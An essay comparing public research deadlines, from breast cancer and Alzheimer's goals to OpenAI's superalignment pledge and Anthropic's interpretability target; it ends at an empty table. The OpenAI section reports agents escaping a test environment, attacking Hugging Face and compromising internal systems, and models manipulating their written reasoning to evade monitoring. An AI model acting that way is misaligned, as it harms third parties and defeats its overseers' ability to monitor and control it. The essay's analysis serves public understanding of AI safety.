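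The Coalition still argued the deadline had been worth setting. It credited the urgency with producing the vaccine, and said researchers now focused more on preventing the disease and deaths from it. It also thought the public conversation had moved away from pink ribbons and simple slogans about mammograms, and that more scientists accepted deadlines and worked with advocates.

A group that spends ten years pursuing one goal probably gets some things done sooner, and the vaccine is a plausible example. But the Coalition was judging its own campaign and could not show what would have happened without the deadline. It had already been very effective without one, when its lobbying led to the Defense Department's breast cancer program in 1992. Congress had given that program nearly $3.8 billion by 2020.

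The Coalition blamed the lack of further progress partly on weak national leadership and the worst global recession since the Great Depression. That could mean the recession that began in 2007, well before the Coalition chose its deadline, or the COVID-19 recession, which came after the deadline had passed. The slow recovery from the first recession may have held back research funding, but the Coalition could have foreseen that in 2010.

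Some patients with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body, complained that the campaign ignored them. The complaint isn't entirely fair to the original plan. In 2011 the Coalition held two expert meetings, one on preventing breast cancer and the other on the causes and prevention of metastasis, and criticized journalists for rarely writing about women with metastatic disease. More than 90% of breast cancer deaths result from the cancer's spread, so the campaign could not have ended those deaths without addressing metastasis.

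But women whose cancer has already spread need better treatments. Research on preventing metastasis may come too late for them, and a vaccine that keeps healthy women from getting breast cancer would not help them. The original promise at least implied that they would stop dying of the disease by 2020. The Coalition, however, could claim to know how to end breast cancer without having found anything that would save them.

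## OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal and its later deadlines

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to solve superintelligence alignment within four years and said that a solution would have to convince outside experts. This was a harder test than the National Breast Cancer Coalition faced, because the coalition decided for itself how close it had come to ending breast cancer. OpenAI's later deadlines, for automating research, don't require it to convince outside experts, and the company has already declared that it met the first one.

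### The July 2023 promise

OpenAI announced the goal on July 5, 2023, so the four-year deadline is July 2027. In the opening lines of the announcement, it described the goal as solving the whole problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but further down it described the goal as solving the "core technical challenges," which leaves out political questions such as whose values these systems should follow.

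OpenAI aimed to align superintelligence, rather than the easier target of human-level AI, because it did not know how fast the technology would advance. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. In the footnote that made the machine learning and safety community the judge of success, OpenAI said that if it could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help that community plan.

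OpenAI needed a new alignment method because the usual one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, depends on human judgment. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody will be able to check it all, and training could reward code that only looks safe.

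### An AI system that does alignment research

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, and then run it on a huge scale. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, told Filan that same month in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he expected to hand over the work one kind of task at a time. He thought AI companies would automate programming and running experiments anyway, so his team would concentrate on harder tasks, such as deciding which experiments were worth running.

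He wanted to automate at least 99% of the tasks. If AI systems take over a share *f* of the work and people do the rest at their old pace, total output grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating 90% of the work multiplies output by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100, but only if people spend no time on the work they hand over. If checking a task takes them 5% as long as doing it, automating 99% of the work multiplies output by only about 17.

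People would have to check this work carefully, because a misaligned system could recommend safety methods that secretly gave it more power. Leike argued that judging alignment research is easier than doing it, especially with help from other AI systems. For example, one system might write code and a second might point out a bug that a person would have missed but can confirm. To test whether this help works, researchers can plant bugs and measure how many more of them people find with it. The team also planned to look inside models for signs of deception, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests would catch them.

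Filan objected that a system capable of alignment research would have to be creative, good at planning and expert in how AI systems go wrong, which might already make it dangerous. He added that anyone who could make such a system safe might have little of the alignment problem left to solve. Leike replied that the first systems could do small, well-defined tasks without pursuing long-term goals. They would help to align a slightly more capable successor, which would help with the next, and so on up to superintelligence. He accepted that nobody could be sure whether AI systems would acquire the useful skills before the dangerous ones.

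The same kind of system could also speed up the work of making AI more powerful. Leike thought alignment would benefit more because far fewer people work on it, but that depends on how companies divide the AI workers. Suppose 1,000 people work on making AI more powerful and 100 on alignment. Giving each group 1,000 AI workers would raise the alignment group from a tenth of the other's size to more than half, but making each group ten times as productive would leave the ratio of their output unchanged. AI workers run on computer chips, so the division depends on how much computing power each group gets. This made the 20% pledge central to the plan.

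### Why four years

Leike told Filan that the team wanted a goal that was ambitious but felt achievable, and an answer that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. He had no similar projects to compare it with, so he judged the goal achievable based on promising ideas and his own growing optimism.

Leike also gave a rough schedule. By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques could make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering. By mid-2026, it should have nearly finished building one. This allowed two years for discovery, after which the project would be largely a delivery goal. But the hardest discovery would come in the last year, when the automated researcher would have to work out how to align superintelligence. Leike said nobody knew what that solution would look like.

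The schedule depended on AI becoming capable enough to help with alignment research in time. Leike's team had tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for this work and found it not smart enough to be much help. If later models also fell short, the project might take longer, but alignment would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive early, the team would have to change its plans. Tying a safety deadline to how quickly the danger develops makes sense, but it also gives the company a ready excuse for being late.

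Filan asked what would happen if AI became capable enough but the alignment methods didn't work. Leike answered, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal." He thought researchers would learn something even from a failure, because they disagreed about how hard the problem was.

He was more worried about a result that nobody could interpret. In his example, a company has a system that is probably safe and could earn a billion dollars a week, but a few experts still have doubts. The company waits a week, and then another, while the pressure to release it grows. To avoid this, he wanted much better ways of measuring alignment, and independent auditors to check the results. He said his team's main job was to convince the scientific and safety communities, because people easily convince themselves of whatever suits them.

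### The first result

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published the team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. They could not study people supervising a superintelligence, so they studied a small AI model supervising a larger one. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained the large model on those answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

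Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

(large model taught by small model − small model) / (large model taught with correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one gets 90% right after learning from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% right after learning from the small model's answers instead, it has recovered half the gap.

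The researchers ran the test on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. When the researchers changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to trust its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, it typically recovered nearly 80%.

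"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" was a promising start because it showed that a strong model trained by a weaker one does not have to copy all the weaker model's mistakes. But no method worked well on every kind of task, and the results were poor for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies align their models.

Burns and colleagues also describe two ways the real problem may be harder. A superintelligence would know a great deal about how people think, so it might imitate their mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), published alongside the paper, announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers to work on such problems.

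### The missing computing power

Leike told Filan that OpenAI chose 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious but left enough computing power to build new models. The 20% applied to both the computing power OpenAI already had and what it had ordered. He thought this commitment might exceed everything the rest of the world was spending on alignment.

By most accounts, the superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of a budget that the company revised every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of the six said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

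The same person said that OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%, so it could even have meant 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until 2026 and still claim to be keeping its promise.

In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi quotes a 2026 New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the superalignment team said it got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that came from the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

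Comparing 20% with 1% or 2% somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its total kept growing. If that total doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 10% of it in 2024 and only 1.25% by July 2027. If OpenAI also spread the pledge evenly over four years, the team would receive 5% of the 2023 amount in its first year, which would be 2.5% of a total twice as large. Even then, a team with 1% or 2% got less than OpenAI had promised.

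When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool," so OpenAI benefited from it even without providing the computing power.

### How the team ended

The team also lost Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who led it with Leike. He sat on the company's board and voted in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work there. Five of Kahn's sources said the team found it harder to get computing power after that, though another said the problem had existed from the beginning. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share.

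Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the superalignment team and moved its members to other groups. The team had about 25 members, fewer than the 30 or so Leike had expected by the end of 2023. In his parting posts, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to make future models safe. That may be a reasonable way to reduce near-term risks, but it differs from the research on future models that the team was supposed to do.

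According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not be isolated. OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives this idea some support in his essay *An Alien Mind*, where he argues that practical progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress in AI. Researchers who work alongside the people building new models may therefore learn more, but they no longer have leaders whose only job is to meet the 2027 deadline.

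In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to meet its pledge to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety and, if it wasn't doing so, what share it was using, according to their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz. OpenAI answered that it was still keeping its commitment, NDTV reported. It added that it had always intended the computing power for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team.

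OpenAI is partly right about this, because its 2023 announcement said many teams would contribute. But the announcement pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." Safety work across the company can also include stopping today's chatbots from giving dangerous advice, which the announcement explicitly treated as separate. OpenAI redefined the pledge by widening what counted, though it kept the 20% and the period. This also made the pledge almost impossible for outsiders to check, because they don't know how much computing power OpenAI has or which projects it counts as safety.

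Within a year, OpenAI had failed to keep its resource pledge as the team and most observers understood it, but its deadline for solving the superalignment problem is not until July 2027.

OpenAI still does alignment research. Pachocki writes that the company invests heavily in it, and that its latest model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better aligned than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tech Brew reports that when The New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion is weak evidence that nobody was doing the work.

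### Two dates for automating research

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it was "plausible" that it would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He called these goals the core of the company's research program.

The word "plausible" signals a forecast rather than a promise, but in September 2026 OpenAI called the intern a goal that it had announced and reached. It could therefore take credit for meeting a deadline it had not firmly committed to.

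The March 2028 date also fits badly with the earlier promise. OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, so it resembles the system that Leike wanted nearly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI now expects to have that system eight months after the deadline for using it to solve alignment. Without it, human researchers or less capable AI systems might still find a solution by July 2027.

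OpenAI has not publicly explained how the two dates relate. Its September progress report, *Research acceleration* (2026), does not mention the 2027 deadline.

### Declaring the intern finished

In that report, published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

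Six months earlier, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the goal as an "autonomous" research intern. A system that works under human direction sounds less impressive, but "autonomous" may have been the journalist's word rather than OpenAI's, and human interns also need direction. The difference in wording is therefore only slight evidence that OpenAI made its goal less ambitious.

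OpenAI's figures leave little doubt that its researchers use AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own) a great deal:

| Measure | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|
| Agent work for each day of human work, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 eight-hour days |
| Daily agent use by the median researcher, at the prices customers pay | More than $600 |
| Daily agent use by a researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 |
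| Successful tasks of four to eight hours in which a person stepped in at least once | Over half |
| Share of agents' output devoted to high-level planning | Minimal |

Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they had much more computing power. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with technical problems because so few people came.

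These numbers mostly measure how much the agents work. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these figures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

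Success rates would be better evidence, and OpenAI says they generally rose between January and July. But an AI system did the grading, and the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Its statement about how often people had to step in covers tasks of four to eight hours, while its definition of an intern includes tasks that take days. People would probably have to step in more often during those longer tasks.

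The claim may still be true. Human interns also need help, and researchers would probably not use a tool so heavily if it kept failing. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to release a system, which is consistent with the company's definition.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result itself. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing a set of research tasks and a pass mark in 2025 and letting an outside group run the test.

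### Automation before safety

OpenAI hopes that automating research will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps build a more capable one, with less and less human involvement. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic, a rival AI company, said in mid-2026 that nobody had achieved this yet but that it "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

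Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, explains why people disagree about whether to pursue self-improving AI. Such systems might discover new ways to keep AI under control. But their abilities might also grow much faster than researchers' understanding of how to align them, until people could no longer control them.

OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely while keeping the systems aligned. It says it can't assume that alignment will improve as fast as AI's capabilities, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make a system safe enough.

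OpenAI had already paused some work that summer. Its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Other research continued, and OpenAI did some of the training in those weeks to test new safety measures.

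A second restriction shows how little a pause may slow a company down. In August, OpenAI saw early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, so it limited where researchers could run the model. Over the next week, their computing use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published on the same day as the progress report, also shows most clearly how far the company is from its 2027 goal. He writes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, but he says this is becoming less dependable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it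 down.

Pachocki also says that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI models apply what they have learned to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. Leike's team was studying this problem in 2023 and had hoped to finish most of the research on its methods by mid-2025. Pachocki, writing ten months before the July 2027 deadline, does not say that OpenAI will miss it, but a complete solution by then would require remarkable progress.

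Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep building much smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. He also wants AI companies to slow down until they agree on safety standards. Kahn finds the argument somewhat circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. Leike's plan had the same feature, and he told Filan that it was "somewhat crazy" but the best one available.

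### Who decides whether a promise came true

OpenAI could announce success in automating research but not in alignment partly because the two claims need different evidence. A company can show that an AI system can do a three-day research task by having it do several, but to show that the system is safe, the company has to establish that the system won't do something terrible in situations nobody has tested.

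Testing a model on a limited number of tasks cannot rule out rare misbehavior. A model that misbehaves on 0.3% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a problem (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so a clean result cannot confidently rule out a rate of nearly 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model doing a million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and a deceptive one might not. Leike told Filan that he wanted much stronger assurance for superintelligence than tests alone could give, perhaps including mathematical proof.

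OpenAI was right to make outsiders' agreement part of the test in its 2023 footnote. But it did not say who belonged to the machine learning and safety community, how many of them had to agree, or what evidence they would see. If most machine learning researchers accepted a solution in 2027 and most safety researchers rejected it, both could claim the footnote supported them. The vagueness matters less if hardly anyone outside OpenAI believes the problem is solved, because the company has then missed its goal.

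The deadline for an automated AI researcher is easier for OpenAI to manage because the target has been described in different ways. Altman spoke of a legitimate researcher, Kahn describes a system that sets its own research questions and needs less human supervision, and Heaven describes many AI agents working together as a full research system. A company could plausibly build one of these by March 2028 without building the others.

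| Promise | Date due | Who judges | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | July 2027 | The machine learning and safety community | Not yet due; team disbanded in 2024 |
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's definition and measurements |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI | Not yet due |

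OpenAI's report at least contains details that outsiders can dispute, including figures that make its agents look less independent. The company says AI developers should have to publish their progress toward recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI published a test for the automated researcher well before March 2028, outsiders could also judge whether it met that deadline.

### Anthropic's 2027 target

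Anthropic has also set a date for a safety discovery in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei compared the aim to a brain scan, which can reveal a disease that a patient has not noticed. Researchers would similarly like to find signs of deception in a model that behaves well when questioned. Like OpenAI, he reasoned from when the world might need an answer. He thought that AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to know so little about how they worked.

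In the same essay, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The company's 2027 goal was at least two years earlier than that range. The goal and the bet aren't identical, since a tool could find most problems in an ordinary model and still fail on a very advanced one. But readers who saw only the goal would have had a more optimistic impression than the full essay gave.

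Researchers had made progress by then. In a medium-sized Anthropic model, they had identified more than 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can recognize. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so they had probably found about 3% at most. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

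Anthropic could test its goal with a similar experiment, in which outsiders plant 100 different flaws in a set of models and count how many its researchers find. But this would show only how well the researchers find flaws that people know how to plant. To know whether they can detect most of the problems that arise by accident, someone would have to know how many such problems there are.

Other researchers doubt that the approach will ever be reliable enough. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he argues against that view in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. His change of mind deserves some weight because he has spent years on this research and has no obvious reason to play down its promise.

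Anthropic's target was not yet due in early December 2026. "By 2027" could mean by the start of that year, less than a month away, or by its end. Pachocki wrote that September that researchers could find small mechanisms inside AI models but could not fully explain how the models worked as a whole. He works for a competitor and was describing the science in general, so he may have underestimated Anthropic's tools. But if he is right about the field, Anthropic will find it hard to show that it can detect most problems in its models, even by the end of 2027.

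## What happens after a deadline is missed

Legislators, the public and researchers have different information about a project and may react differently when it misses a deadline, though critics of public deadlines often warn that a sponsor who misses one will lose money and trust.

The US government's promise to defeat Alzheimer's disease by 2025 is the best recent example of how funders react to a missed deadline, because the date has passed and the budget records are detailed.

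### The Alzheimer's promise

Congress passed the National Alzheimer's Project Act in December 2010, and President Barack Obama signed it on January 4, 2011. The act required the health department, HHS, to write a national plan and update it every year with help from an advisory council, but it provided no research money.

The people writing the U.S. Alzheimer's plan set a target of 2025 in their January 2012 draft, but some of the outside advisers wanted 2020. "We want to be bold," said Jennifer Manly of Columbia University, according to the Associated Press (2012). Ronald Petersen, the neurologist who chaired the advisory council, said that the earlier date would add urgency but that the council had to balance this against scientific credibility. He did not expect a cure by 2020, but he told Wadman, in *U.S. Aims for Effective Alzheimer's Treatment Strategy by 2020*, that he thought better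 drug targets and faster drug approval were realistic aims for that year.

Petersen also explained how a plan with no funding could raise money. The government was spending less than $500 million a year on Alzheimer's research, and the council might recommend about $2 billion. Advocacy groups could then take that figure to Congress and ask how it would respond.

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* on May 15, 2012, and kept the 2025 deadline. The plan's first goal, as worded in its heading, is to "prevent and effectively treat" the disease by that year. The text below the heading is more modest. It describes developing effective ways to prevent and treat the disease, and mentions research that could delay its onset, reduce its symptoms and slow its progression. A drug that slowed the disease a little would count as progress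 under the text but would fall well short of the goal in the heading.

The department promised to set interim milestones with "ambitious deadlines." Its research advisers proposed one in HHS's *Research Subcommittee Recommendations*: by 2020, the public should have treatments that significantly slowed the disease or relieved its symptoms much better than existing ones. At the end of 2020, the FDA had approved no drug that slowed Alzheimer's, a clear warning five years before the main deadline.

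### Turning the date into a budget

The first funding increases were modest. NIH moved an extra $50 million to Alzheimer's research in 2012, and Obama requested $80 million more for 2013.

Researchers soon argued that the planned work was too small for the goal. In 2014, a group including William Klunk, an Alzheimer's specialist at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed large increases in the scope and scale of the research milestones (Medical Xpress, 2014). NIH eventually had more than 150 milestones with criteria for success, based on advice from over 350 experts and advocates (*AD+ADRD Research Implementation Milestones* database).

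Congress also required NIH to estimate each year how much extra money it needed to reach the 2025 goal. The estimate goes to the president and then to Congress without the usual changes by budget officials. Only cancer and HIV/AIDS research had the same arrangement, according to the National Institute on Aging's *NIA and the National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease*. NIH (2015) presented the first estimate that July and asked for an additional $323 million for fiscal 2017. It planned to produce a new estimate every year through fiscal 2025.

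This made the date useful in a way the 1976 cancer deadline never was. Legislators could compare their spending with the amount NIH scientists said the goal required, and advocates could ask them to fund the difference.

NIH funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*. That is almost nine times as much, or about six times after adjusting for inflation. Before inflation, NIH's total budget grew by only about half over the same period, so general support for medical research cannot explain most of the increase.

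The date probably helped, but Congress had other reasons to spend more. The population was aging, and Alzheimer's and related dementias cost the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid an estimated $246 billion in 2025. The advisory council also asked directly for more federal spending in 110 of its 285 recommendations, by GAO's count. And Congress could have requested a yearly estimate from NIH without any deadline, by asking how much good research NIH was turning away.

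### What patients had by the end of 2025

By the deadline, doctors could prescribe two drugs that slow early Alzheimer's, lecanemab and donanemab. Both are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. (The FDA had approved a third, aducanumab, in 2021 over the objections of its outside advisers, but the manufacturer gave it up in 2024.)

The main lecanemab trial followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. Doctors scored their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, where a higher score is worse. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points among people who took the drug and 1.66 among those who took a placebo, so the drug slowed decline by 27%. The difference of 0.45 points equals about five months of decline at the placebo group's pace.

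Donanemab slowed decline by 29% on the same scale, in a trial of 1,736 people that lasted about as long. Treated patients still got worse in both trials. Brain scans showed swelling in about 13% of people taking lecanemab and 24% of those taking donanemab. The swelling usually caused no symptoms, though a few patients died. Neither drug is approved for people with advanced disease.

Evidence on prevention was weaker. The Alzheimer's researcher Randall Bateman told the government's advisers in February 2026 that long-term treatment with another antibody, gantenerumab, had halved the risk of progression in a study of people with a rare inherited form of the disease. That result may not apply to the far more common form that begins in old age. In U.S. POINTER, a large American trial, a structured program of exercise, diet and mental activity improved older people's thinking more than a self-guided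 one did. The Alzheimer's Association (2026), a charity that helped lobby for the 2011 Act, estimates that the benefit was equivalent to offsetting up to two years of normal age-related decline. But the trial measured thinking skills and did not show that fewer people developed dementia.

Doctors had also gained blood tests for the disease. Testing had previously required an expensive brain scan or a spinal puncture. The blood tests make it easier to find patients early enough to treat, but they are not a treatment. The country had therefore missed the goal in the plan's heading, but had made some progress toward the one in its text.

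### Whether the date survived

On October 1, 2024, fifteen months before the deadline, Congress renewed the Alzheimer's project through 2035. The renewal is therefore not evidence that legislators forgave a failure. They may have thought the work was worth continuing whether or not it met the goal.

HHS acknowledged in April 2026 that it had missed its 2025 deadline for Alzheimer's disease. Its *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), released that month, says that 2025 had ended and the disease was "not yet entirely preventable or treatable." HHS was more open about this than the National Cancer Institute, which let its own 2015 goal fade away. But the same passage gives the original aim as to prevent "or" effectively treat the disease, while the plan's list of goals has "and." The word "entirely" also makes the shortfall sound smaller than it was.

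The wording of the goal changed over the next few months:

| Document | Research goal | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First national plan, May 2012 | Prevent and effectively treat the disease | 2025 |
| 2025 plan, released April 2026 | Prevent and effectively treat the disease | 2025 in the list of goals, none in the chapter heading |
| GAO report, June 2026 | Prevent and effectively treat the disease | None |
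| New national plan, October 2026 | Accelerate discovery and innovation to prevent and treat the disease | None reported |

In February, Lamont and Okafor, the HHS staff in charge of the plan, told the advisory council that they wanted to build a new goal instead of just changing the year to 2035, according to the Advisory Council on Alzheimer's Research, Care, and Services' *Summary of Meeting* (2026). HHS (2026) announced the last change on October 22, replacing its six goals with four. Walters (2026) gives no date for any of the new goals in *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention*.

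HHS therefore dropped the date rather than moving it. It also replaced a goal of achieving a result with a goal of accelerating discovery. The government can do that every year without ever producing an effective treatment, so nobody will be able to show that it missed the new goal. The department did at least make the change in public and ask for comments first, and it says it will measure progress in its 2027 update.

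HHS had already made its progress harder to follow by leaving an appendix out of the plan from 2020 onward. For several years, the appendix had given targets and time frames for some activities. Officials told GAO that it was onerous to produce and that few people seemed interested.

Few of the advisers who had followed the goal were still on the council when it came due. HHS dismissed 11 of the council's 12 outside members in August 2025, though nothing indicates that the dismissals were related to the deadline. The council held no public meetings between January 2025 and February 2026. At the February meeting, Jonathan Weiss, one of the new members, asked why such large investments in research had done so little for patients.

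Congress increased funding for Alzheimer's research in the first year after the missed deadline. The president signed the $100 million increase on February 3, 2026, bringing the yearly total to about $3.9 billion, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *$100 Million Increase for Alzheimer's and Dementia Research Signed into Law* (2026). NIH scientists also continued to estimate each year how much more funding they needed. Their estimate for fiscal 2027 was another $187.21 million, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Alzheimer's Research Funding* (2026) from the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, the association's lobbying arm. The group's fact sheet gives the national goal without a year.

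However, funding growth had slowed. Funding rose by an average of 18% a year between 2011 and 2024, but the 2026 increase was less than 3%, roughly enough to cover inflation. Since spending had already reached $3.9 billion in 2024, the slowdown began before the deadline passed, so missing the deadline cannot have caused it.

### Fusion ignition by 2012

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. Its builders wanted to reach ignition, which they came to define as getting more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered to the target. The US Energy Department set up the National Ignition Campaign to do this by the end of September 2012.

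The campaign missed its deadline by a wide margin. Computer models had predicted that the capsules would ignite, but the capsules did not behave as predicted. The department reviewed the program that autumn and told Congress it was too early to say whether the facility could achieve ignition. The department ended the campaign as a separate effort and gave more of the laser's time to other experiments for the nuclear weapons program.

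Researchers kept working on ignition with the time they had left. On December 5, 2022, ten years after the deadline, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the reaction released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times as much.

The National Ignition Facility survived its missed deadline partly because the government also uses it to study nuclear weapons without exploding them. Congress therefore had a reason to fund it even if it never achieved ignition. A laboratory built only to achieve ignition might have closed in 2013, and people would now think of the goal as impossible.

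### A speech program that met its target

Meeting a deadline doesn't guarantee more money either. In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year program to build computers that could understand spoken sentences. A study group wrote down the target in advance. A system had to understand continuous speech from several cooperative people, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. ARPA spent about $15 million on the program.

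In 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's system, Harpy, passed the test. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5% of the sentences that five speakers read to it, as the speech scientist Dennis Klatt reported in a review of the program the following year. ARPA still turned down the researchers' proposal for another five years, and did not pay for a large speech program again until the 1980s.

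People involved have given different reasons. The target allowed an artificial grammar, and Harpy relied on one. It could recognize only sentences that fitted a network its designers had prepared, so it would fail when a user phrased a request in an unexpected way. It was also too slow for practical use on the computers of the time. ARPA, meanwhile, was under pressure to support research with more immediate military uses.

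The researchers had met the target as written, but the agency wanted something it could use. A precise measure prevents arguments about whether a sponsor kept its promise, but the funder may still not care about what was measured. The program had a considerable technical legacy, since later speech recognition systems used a version of Harpy's method for searching through possible sentences.

### An HIV vaccine by 2007

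On May 18, 1997, President Bill Clinton called on the country to develop an AIDS vaccine within ten years, and he compared the goal to Kennedy's Moon landing. He announced a new vaccine research center at NIH but no large new budget, and some AIDS activists criticized him for that.

US government spending on HIV vaccine research rose from about $270 million in 2000 to about $660 million in 2007, but no vaccine was close when the ten-year deadline passed in May 2007. That September, the drug company Merck and its partners stopped a major trial because the vaccine did not work. It later appeared that some of the men who received it had been more likely to become infected.

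After a meeting with researchers in March 2008, NIH moved money toward basic research on how the immune system might block the virus, and it cancelled a large trial of another vaccine. Officials were reacting to the failed trial, not to Clinton's deadline, which few people mentioned by then. In 2009 a trial of more than 16,000 people in Thailand found that a different vaccine reduced infections by 31%, too little for general use, and later attempts to improve on it failed.

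No HIV vaccine has been licensed yet, but researchers have found other ways to prevent infection. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young African women who received an injection of the drug lenacapavir every six months caught HIV. A sponsor who judged the field only by Clinton's goal of a vaccine would have missed this progress.

### Funding before and after each date

The table compares funding near each deadline with funding afterward. The figures are in current dollars, and those for speech, HIV and ignition are approximate. The cancer figures are the National Cancer Institute's appropriations after the 1976 deadline.

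| Goal | Date due | Result | Funding near the date | Funding afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
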